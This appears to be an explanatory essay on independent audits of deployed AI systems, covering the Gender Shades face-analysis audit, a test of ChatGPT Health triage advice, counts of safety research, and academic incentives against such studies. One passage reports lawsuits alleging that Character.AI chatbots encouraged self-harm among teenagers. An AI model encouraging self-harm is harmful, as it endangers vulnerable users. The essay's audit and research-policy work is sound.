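# Incentives to Fund and Publish Independent Studies of Deployed AI Systems

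## What counts as an independent study of a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is an AI model or product that the public, customers or institutions already use, such as a chatbot on a phone, a program that scores loan applications, or a face-analysis service that other firms build into their own software. The company that makes such a system usually tests it and publishes some of the results. A study is independent when the company cannot control its question, method or publication. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018) argued that the number of AI systems was growing faster than the number of studies of their behaviour, and called this the "AI knowledge gap".

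A behavioural study gives a system chosen inputs, or observes it in use, and measures what it does, without needing to know how it works inside. Epstein and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab identified three components: an AI system in a controlled environment, a systematic set of inputs (which they call stimuli, as psychologists do) and a measure of behaviour. The inputs are systematic if the researcher chooses them in advance and varies them in a planned way, so that she can trace a difference in the output to a difference in the input. Posting a chatbot's bad answer to a single question doesn't allow that comparison.

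An independent study can require very little access to the system. Sometimes researchers have the software on their own machines. More often they use an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the company's servers. Where a company offers neither, researchers can still use their own scripts to observe the product from outside, as one group did in 2014 to see whether online shops charged different customers different prices.

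### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each service labeled a photographed face as male or female. None of the companies reported in its documentation how the feature scored on existing tests of gender classification.

For inputs, the two researchers first looked at two existing face collections, but lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences. The six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite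 ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final skin-type ratings on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification that doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

The tests took place in April and May 2017 and measured each service's behaviour by the share of faces in each group that it labelled wrongly.

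| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. A buyer who saw only those figures would not have known that one service misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

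The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, so poor photographs rather than dark skin might have caused the services' errors. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included people of both skin groups. The pattern held, and Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and nobody else. The researchers could not determine why, because they had access only to the services' inputs and outputs. They suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

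Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies audited. Its product also performed best overall. A sceptic may question the audit's independence for these reasons, but the published results included a 20.8% error rate for Microsoft's product on darker-skinned women, which reflected poorly on the company.

### What happened to the products afterwards

The companies received the paper, with their names removed, in December 2017, and it became public in February 2018. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same photographs through the three services again and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates for each service's best and worst groups.

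| Service | In the 2018 audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not measured | 31.4 |

All three audited companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the systems had become fairer without becoming less accurate overall. Amazon's service still mislabelled nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

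This comparison is weaker evidence of publication's effect than an experiment would be. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so nobody knows whether they had started out worse and improved at the same rate. The researchers also didn't pick the two companies at random; Kairos had commented publicly on the first audit, and Amazon was selling face recognition to police forces. An IBM representative told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had taken up the questions the paper raised and tested the model against them. If that is right, the work began well before the December notice. Buolamwini, who wrote the first audit, was also measuring its effects.

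The audit also covered only one task, gender labelling, and one set of photographs. The auditors had not released the photographs, but the paper described how to assemble the set, so a company could have tuned its product to similar faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Some of these produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

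The follow-up shows that large improvements were feasible within months and that they occurred in the areas the audit had identified. Publication probably caused some of the change, but nobody can determine how much from three audited companies and two others that had no baseline.

IBM withdrew its service in 2020. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded, explains in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it no longer shares the photographs used in both audits because European data-protection law covers many of them. It has released the services' original outputs instead.

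### The same method on a chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine on 23 February, tested its advice on how urgently patients need care. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, described the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product in its announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

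The system was the version of ChatGPT Health available to users. The inputs were 60 written cases from 21 medical specialties, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 exchanges. The versions changed the patient's race or gender, added a barrier such as having no insurance, or included someone playing down the symptoms. For the measure, three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was, and the team compared the chatbot's advice with their judgments.

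According to epocrates' summary, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly but failed on less obvious dangers. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure but still recommended waiting. When someone in the scenario minimised the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice rose nearly twelvefold. Race and gender made no significant difference. Messages pointing to a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

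These results are serious but have limits. Sixty cases in sixteen versions make 960 exchanges, so each version ran only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second try. The 960 answers also come from just 60 underlying stories, all written by physicians, and real patients describe themselves less clearly. The number of people at risk is uncertain too. Mount Sinai cited an OpenAI figure of about 40 million daily users, but Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, wrote that OpenAI had so far opened the product to a small group of early users. The larger number probably counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

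The result also applies only to one product and one set of cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the general chatbot ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in only 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions. This is not evidence that ChatGPT Health has improved, because both the product and the questions were different. To show a change, someone would have to test the new version on the original questions.

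Public broadcasters have come closer to doing so. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists grade answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. For the BBC, which had also run an earlier round, the share fell from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies in the sense used here, but they have a stake in the results because the assistants summarise their journalism and may take their audience.

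### Who does the study, and when

A first-party study is one that the company carries out itself. In a second-party study, the company hires or invites outsiders, and in a third-party study, the outsiders have no such tie. The distinction matters because whoever designs a study makes choices that affect the result. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new model and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors had counted them all.

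Second-party work ranges from short consulting contracts to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. Whether the work is independent depends on the terms of the agreement, above all on whether the evaluator has a publication right, which is a contractual right to publish findings without the company's approval, with or without redactions. Funding is a separate matter, because a company can pay for a study and give up control of it, and a researcher who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to test.

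Timing also affects whether a study is independent. Before release, outsiders can normally reach a system only if the company lets them in, so outside testing at that stage is second-party work almost by definition. Its great advantage is that a bad result can still stop or delay a launch. But the system tested may differ from the product sold, because companies add instructions and filters around a model and keep updating it. Once the product is on sale, a hospital or a university can examine it as a customer would, and examine it again after the next update.

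### Why reading the source code is not enough

Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, two computer scientists who also worked on the AI knowledge gap paper, argued in a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, that outsiders would still need such photographs and patient stories even if they had the code. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) made the case at length in *Machine behaviour*, published in the journal Nature. Its 23 authors included economists, biologists, political scientists, and researchers from Microsoft, Facebook and Google.

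One of their reasons is that a trained model can be so complicated that its own makers cannot explain how it reaches an output, even when the code that trains it is short and simple. Another is that companies keep the code and training data of widely used systems secret, and outsiders can often see only the inputs and outputs. The last is that some behaviour appears only when a system interacts with the world. Trading programs, for example, can fall into patterns that nobody had seen before once they start reacting to one another in a market.

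In Nautilus, the two computer scientists also appealed to Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, the mathematicians who proved that no general procedure can settle certain questions about every possible program. This is the weakest part of their argument, and the practical reasons are sufficient without it. An engineer can still prove something about one particular program, and a thousand good answers from a chatbot do not prove that the next will be good.

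Rahwan and colleagues proposed a separate science of machine behaviour, modelled on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. They observed that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and that builders want to know whether a system does its job, such as whether a spam filter catches spam or a car reaches its destination in the rain. They wanted researchers to ask a wider set of questions, including how such systems affect the people around them. The new field would need both engineers, who rarely have formal training in experimental method or causal inference, and social scientists, who have that training but often cannot judge whether an AI technique suits its task. Rahwan and Cebrian admitted that their social science collaborators had often shown them that their research questions were badly framed.

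"Machine behaviour", the Nature paper, warns that studying how a machine behaves does not mean holding it responsible. People answer for the machines they put to use, just as an owner answers for a dog that bites. The paper also calls for studying a machine's internal workings. Mechanism is one of the four kinds of question it borrows from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, along with function, development and evolutionary history. Gender Shades shows why mechanism belongs on that list, since its auditors could measure the errors precisely but could not say what produced them.

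None of the studies described here needed a new scientific instrument or a company's secrets. Epstein and colleagues attribute the shortage of such work mainly to incentives, which they think favour building new systems over examining existing ones. If they are right, we first need to explain why universities and companies reward this work so little. Makers of electrical goods, cars and medicines once faced far less outside testing than they do now, and how that changed is documented. It is harder to determine which of those arrangements would lead to findings about AI products being published without the companies controlling them.

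## How far does research on AI behaviour lag behind the systems in use?

A direct test of the AI knowledge gap would need yearly counts of both the systems in use and the studies of their behaviour. Epstein and colleagues had no list of systems in use, so they counted research papers instead and called the result "proxy evidence". Other researchers have since counted different things, and their results don't all agree.

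### A keyword count at one conference

Epstein and colleagues searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from 1987 to 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. They counted a paper as introducing a new model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce". They counted it as a study of existing models if the abstract contained "we study", "we examine", "we compare" or "we analyze" and none of the first four terms. The running total of papers introducing new models grew much faster than the total of studies of existing ones.

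This rule favours the new-model group. A paper with words from both lists always goes into that group, so an abstract reading "we examine three commercial face-analysis services using a new set of photographs" would count as a new model. "New" and "novel" are also common words, whereas the other list has only four set phrases. An abstract that used "we test", "we evaluate" or "we audit" could fall into neither group. Some errors favour the other group. For example, "we analyze the convergence of a known algorithm" would count as a study of an existing model, although it describes mathematics.

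The gap between running totals can widen even when interest in studying existing systems is steady. If a conference accepts 100 papers on new models and 20 studies of existing ones every year, the totals differ by 80 after one year and by 800 after ten, although the balance never changes. Showing that studies are falling behind would require looking at their share of each year's papers.

The count's most serious weakness is that it covers papers rather than products. Many models in conference papers never reach a customer, and a company can sell a product without publishing a paper about it. One popular product may attract a hundred studies while a less familiar one attracts none. The count also covers only one technical conference, so it may miss studies published elsewhere, such as audits of shopping sites. It ends in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT.

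This leaves the modest finding that engineers at NIPS described their work as new far more often than as a study of something that already existed.

### Research on high-risk uses

A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), came closer to products in use. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Of these papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate.

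To find these papers, they first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "control", which roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then read the titles and abstracts and rejected about two-thirds of what was left. A language model assigned each remaining paper to one of eight topics, such as privacy or alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

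AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper, a method they call fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half a paper. This method reduced the collection to the equivalent of 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers.

The team measured attention to risky uses with a separate keyword search of the whole collection, including the papers not about safety. The table gives the results, adjusted for authorship.

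| Area | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
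| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these areas account for about 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones. These figures may overstate the amount of research on risk. The search terms for finance were "finance" and "financial", so a paper on building a better stock-market forecaster would count. Only 18% of the finance papers were safety research. Multiplying each row by its safety share leaves roughly 110 of the 290 papers, or about 2% of the adjusted collection.

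The keyword search also missed relevant work. Its medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would not find a paper about patients or diagnosis that used none of these words. The choice of institutions excluded far more. Mount Sinai is not among the eleven institutions, so its test of ChatGPT Health could not have counted even if it had appeared in time. The team also left out system cards, in which companies describe new models and the tests run on them, although these contain much of what companies publish about safety.

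A paper's topic also doesn't show whether anyone examined a deployed AI system, since a paper on misinformation may test a model that exists only in a laboratory. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate how many of the papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. These figures are rough, but even the highest would mean that most testing research focuses on systems before release.

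Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise its own product's failures. But university researchers have no such product to protect, and they reached only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies might hold academics back indirectly by keeping usage records to themselves. Many useful studies, however, including Gender Shades and the test of ChatGPT Health, don't require these records, so some of the reasons for the shortage must lie within universities.

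The two groups have similar totals but study different things. Relative to their output, companies published twice as many papers on accuracy as universities did, while universities published nearly three times as many on misinformation. Without the accuracy papers, the shares are about 5.4% for universities and 3.0% for companies. Companies have their own reasons to study invented facts and faulty code, which make a product less useful to the people who pay for it, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people.

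### What developers report and what outsiders add

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues tried to measure how much each paper reveals, which a count of papers doesn't show. Their study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and covered 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Companies wrote about 155 of them, and universities, non-profit groups and government bodies wrote the rest. The team compared these reports with 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties.

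For each of seven kinds of social impact, an annotator gave the source a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 meant no evaluation.
- 1 meant a vague statement, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 meant concrete results without enough explanation of the method.
- 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and its context.

The team adapted the scale for environmental and financial costs to account for information such as the hardware used. When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

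First-party sources averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64. The first-party average appears to include studies that developers published after release, since their release reports alone averaged 0.56. A third-party result is an outside evaluation of one model, so a paper that tests ten models produces ten results.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Average score of companies' release reports | Third-party results |
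|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive or harmful content | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The contrast between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much more thorough the outsiders are. A developer that wrote nothing about privacy received a zero for privacy. The team found third-party studies by searching for work on these topics, so an outsider who had never looked at privacy did not receive a zero for it. Release reports contained nothing on a given kind of impact in about two-thirds of cases, and excluding those cases raises their average to roughly 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but the main difference is that developers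 often reported nothing at all.

Third-party results were also unevenly spread across topics. About half concerned sensitive or harmful content, and none concerned the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can test a chatbot for insults by sending it messages, but only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them.

The release reports became less informative over time, though not steadily. Across all seven kinds of impact, the average score was 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.50 a year later and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, when the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Environmental reporting did not recover, and its score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later.

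The early figures rest on only a few models, four in that quarter of 2022. Many new developers entered the sample later, so a decline could come from newcomers who had never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive releases from the same developer. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early language models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague statements for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines. In interviews, developers told the team that such reporting had low priority.

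The scores measure whether a source reported an evaluation and in how much detail, not the evaluation's quality, so a carefully described test that measured the wrong thing could earn a 3. The study covered models apart from the products built on them, so it leaves out the filters and instructions that shape what a customer sees. Some of its authors disclosed that they belong to organisations whose models or evaluations were in the sample.

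### Two newer counts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2020 and 2025 to test an argument that safety research neglects harm to Black communities. A language model read the abstracts and identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. The study defined safety narrowly, centring it on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, while ethics covered matters such as discrimination and privacy.

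Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% drew it from audits. For the ethics papers, the shares were 4.8% and 4.9%. Together these are fewer than 440 papers, or about 0.6% of the whole collection, even if no paper belongs to both groups. The true number is probably higher, because an abstract may not mention the source of the evidence, and Silva did not classify the evidence in papers outside safety and ethics.

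Safety papers rarely used evidence from products in use, yet their share of the total rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%.

The other count indicates that many people test AI products. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They found 18,574, excluding papers that tested only unreleased models, and estimated from a sample that their search had missed several thousand more. Medicine accounted for 6,108 of the papers they found. Strauss and colleagues counted only 53 medical papers from the universities they covered, so the totals depend heavily on where one searches.

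Many of these studies examined old models. Gringras and Salahshoor ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many ability tests. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the models studied and the best available was also widening by about 4 points a year.

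The size of this lag is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when testing took place, so the researchers had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The best available model is also a questionable standard for judging research on deployed systems. If a hospital still uses a cheaper model from two years ago, a study of that model covers a system in use. The greater danger is that readers apply the result to other systems, since about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

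The studies also focus mostly on one supplier. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues of 4,609 evaluations of language models in clinical medicine, in which OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those tested. Only nineteen of the evaluations were prospective randomised controlled trials, which assign people at random to a treatment or tool and then follow what happens. A hospital may learn little from this research about the less famous program it has bought, or about how doctors and patients fare once they start using it.

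### What a count can establish

The counts by Epstein, Strauss and Reuel and their colleagues have different flaws, and together they support a limited conclusion. Authors at a major technical conference presented most of their work as new. Leading companies and universities devoted a small share of their generative-AI papers to high-risk uses. Developers left most kinds of social impact out of their release reports, and outsiders covered some of those gaps well and others not at all. These findings don't show that systems are multiplying faster than studies, because none of the researchers counted the systems. Studies have become numerous too, and Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published in just over four years. The evidence is much stronger for a gap in which systems and behaviours researchers examine, and how promptly, than for a gap in the number of studies.

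A deeper objection to all such counts is that they don't show whether anyone studied the behaviours that matter. In a count, the fiftieth test of whether a chatbot can be made to insult someone weighs as much as the first test of whether it recognises an emergency. Gender Shades was a single paper, yet it exposed a serious failure. A low share of papers does little harm if those papers cover the important dangers, while a high share can still leave dangers unstudied if most of the papers repeat one another.

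This objection holds for totals but is weaker where the count is zero. In five years of generative-AI papers from eleven of the institutions best placed to study the problem, Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Researchers elsewhere may have studied these subjects, and a keyword search can miss a paper, but the problem was already serious enough to reach the courts. By then, Character.AI, whose users converse with invented personalities, faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers.

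## Why do academic careers reward building AI systems over studying them?

Suppose a doctoral student in computer science wants to work on how chatbots judge medical emergencies. She could spend a year developing a method that makes language models better at judging them, or testing a product that people already use and describing what it does. Testing the product might help patients sooner, but her career depends on the reviewers who decide whether a conference accepts her paper, the researchers who may cite it, and the committees that award jobs, grants and tenure (a permanent university post).

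### What reviewers look for

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, where reviewers judge each paper against written criteria. Epstein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI conferences commonly rejected papers that offered no specific technical advance on existing algorithms, though they gave no rejection figures. NeurIPS (2026) now tells its reviewers that a paper can be original without a new method, and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are just as valuable. Its *Call For Papers 2026* also encourages in-depth analysis of how existing methods behave.

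The student will find it harder to show that her paper is significant. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether other people are likely to use or build on a paper's ideas, and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work. A new triage method could meet both criteria. ChatGPT Health's failures in emergencies matter a great deal to patients, but a paper reporting them gives another engineer little to build on. A sympathetic reviewer could still defend the paper, because NeurIPS also counts unique data and advances in understanding. The paper would be harder to defend at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, where the review form's examples of a significant contribution are strong theoretical insights and well-supported empirical improvements.

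Computer scientists can also see results about a single product as too narrow. A weakness in a published training method concerns the whole field because any engineer can use the method. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, combines a model, instructions and filters in one company's product, and other chatbots may not share its weaknesses. A reviewer will naturally ask whether the result holds for language models in general, and outside researchers often can't answer because they can't inspect the product's components. NeurIPS has a category for papers inspired by a particular real-world use, but it still wants those papers to offer insights that guide the development of methods.

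A social science journal may turn the same paper down for the opposite reason. Its readers want to learn about people, companies or institutions, and they would learn little about these from an error rate for one version of a chatbot. Few of the journal's reviewers could check the paper's many details about software settings and the exact wording of questions. Epstein and colleagues noted that social scientists often lack the training to install an AI system or send requests to a company's API, while AI researchers have little incentive to learn a field such as criminal justice from scratch. They didn't estimate how many studies this prevents.

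Medical journals publish studies of deployed AI systems more readily. Nature Medicine published the test of ChatGPT Health, and about a third of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor found were on medicine. Medical researchers have long tested products that other people make, and doctors need the results. The same project could therefore bring more credit in a medical school than in a computer science department, so incentives explain the preference for building systems much better in computer science than in universities as a whole.

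### Null results and replications

The student may also find nothing wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues detected no significant effect of a patient's race or gender on ChatGPT Health's advice, which is useful for a hospital to know. That result alone would have been hard to publish at a machine-learning conference. In 2026 NeurIPS began asking authors in its main track to choose a contribution type. One type is for negative results, and NeurIPS warns that these face a high bar for significance and originality. It tells reviewers that such a result must contradict a popular belief and must rest on deeper analysis than noting that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped.

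Both of NeurIPS's example papers for this category reach conclusions that apply far beyond one product. One proves that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other challenges the standard explanation of why neural networks work on data they weren't trained on.

A finding of no racial bias might count as surprising, since many readers would expect some. NeurIPS's demand for deeper analysis is a bigger obstacle, because anyone who tests a closed product from outside may be unable to explain the result, as the Gender Shades auditors were. But NeurIPS has good reason to ask for it, since too few cases or a poor measure can also produce a null result, and reviewers need some way to rule that out.

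A finding of no difference is hard to oversell, but ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, acknowledges on its blog-post track page that competitive and noisy reviewing gives researchers an incentive to oversell their results.

Replications face a similar problem. If someone repeated the ChatGPT Health test after an update, a hospital would learn whether the product had improved, but the paper would contain hardly any new ideas. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward replication, because a replication produces no new architecture, record score or dataset. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge have a reason to stress the problem, since they are promoting their own programme, but they have also spent eight years trying to win credit for this work. They started with a small challenge in 2018, moved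 to a more prestigious journal in 2023, held their own conference in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

Even now, the replications don't appear in the proceedings of NeurIPS. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has to accept them first, and NeurIPS then gives them a place at the conference. Some smaller fields have gone further. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, the main European conference on search technology, invites attempts to reproduce other people's work, whether or not they succeed.

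Missing code makes replication harder. Epstein and colleagues cited a finding that only 6% of 400 authors at two leading AI conferences had shared the code for their new algorithms. That figure dates from 2018, but Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) says that many papers still come without code. The project aims to have coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML 2026. If that works, it will make published methods much easier to check, but it won't help anyone repeat a test on a product version that the company has since replaced.

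### A study of GPT-5.5 at NeurIPS

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The table sets later changes to the product beside the NeurIPS calendar.

| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Release | |
| 6 May | | Full papers due |
| About the end of May | New answer style for GPT-5.5 Instant | |
| 22 July | | Reviews go to authors |
| By late August | GPT-5.6 Sol behind the higher reasoning options | |
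| 24 September | | Decisions |
| 8 December | | Main conference opens in Sydney |

The student would have had 13 days between the release and the deadline. That is long enough to run an existing benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule), but rarely long enough to write new medical cases, have physicians grade them and describe the results. People who already have a test ready therefore have an advantage. Research on real users would take longer still, and the NeurIPS evaluations track, which has the same deadlines, requires documentation of ethics approval for such studies.

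Even a team that met the deadline would have studied a product that changed during peer review. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed the fast version of the model to make its answers easier to read, with fewer long bullet lists. A user later asked on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?* According to the reply, which cited the company's help centre, GPT-5.5 Instant was still the default, but on eligible plans the Medium, High and Extra High reasoning options now ran on the newer model.

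In December, seven and a half months after the release, the paper's error rate will be a poor guide for someone choosing a chatbot. Other researchers can still put the study's questions to newer models and use its results as a baseline for judging whether the product has improved. They may also be able to retest the old model, since OpenAI kept earlier models available to programmers through its API after removing them from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). But a model reached through the API lacks the instructions and filters that shaped what ChatGPT's users saw.

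By December, a paper on a new triage method would also be seven months old, and its scores would be just as out of date. But other engineers could still apply the method to the latest model, while the student who described GPT-5.5 would have to explain why an old version matters.

She could avoid some of the delay. TMLR and several other journals accept papers throughout the year, and NeurIPS is presenting 88 journal papers at its 2026 conference, 64 of them from TMLR. Researchers can also post a manuscript online before peer review to share the findings quickly, even if formal credit comes later. Nature Medicine published the test of ChatGPT Health within eight weeks of the product's launch in January. Publication is therefore slow partly because researchers rely on annual conferences, though few teams will have 60 cases and three physicians ready when a product launches.

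### Citations, hiring and grants

Citations are the most visible sign of a published paper's success. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, examined what highly cited papers present as worthwhile. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they analysed the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They labelled sentences by the values they appealed to, and gave most of these sentences more than one label.

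*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that 87% of the papers in a 2021 version of the study appealed to performance. Novelty, efficiency and generalisation (how well a method works beyond the data used to develop it) were also common. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. For example, the overall accuracy figures in Gender Shades hid large differences between groups.

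The 87% figure doesn't show that emphasising performance earns citations, because the sample includes only successful papers, and rarely cited papers may emphasise it just as often. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) traced such values over time but left their relation to citations, funding and seniority for future work.

Researchers cite the things they use, which is a simpler reason to expect studies of products to earn fewer citations. Everyone who adopts a new method or compares another method with it has a reason to cite the paper that introduced it. People writing about a particular product will cite a study of its behaviour, but their interest fades when the product changes. Gender Shades kept attracting citations, probably because it also gave other auditors a way to compare error rates across combinations of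 skin type and gender.

Hiring and tenure committees can't read everything a candidate has written, so they are likely to look at where the papers appeared and how often they have been cited. A committee that does this favors the work conference reviewers prefer, even if its own members want more studies of products in use. A student who expects to face such a committee has a reason, from the start, to develop a new triage method rather than study one already in use.

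Grants add another delay. An applicant has to describe her project, wait for a decision and often hire someone before the work can begin. By then the system may have changed, as GPT-5.5 did noticeably within about five weeks of its release. She could propose to study whichever chatbots are popular when the money arrives, but a panel would find that plan harder to assess than a proposal for a new method. Both effects are plausible inferences from how committees and panels work, but Birhane and colleagues studied only papers and did not track researchers' job searches or compare their grant applications.

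### The pull of industry

Many new computer science PhDs never come up for tenure. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, and 31.59% went into academia. The report describes industry's share as flat since 2022, but the figures in its education chapter point to a fall. The number joining companies rose only from 280 to 288, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Among those who joined companies, universities or governments, the share joining companies therefore fell from about 77% to 65%.

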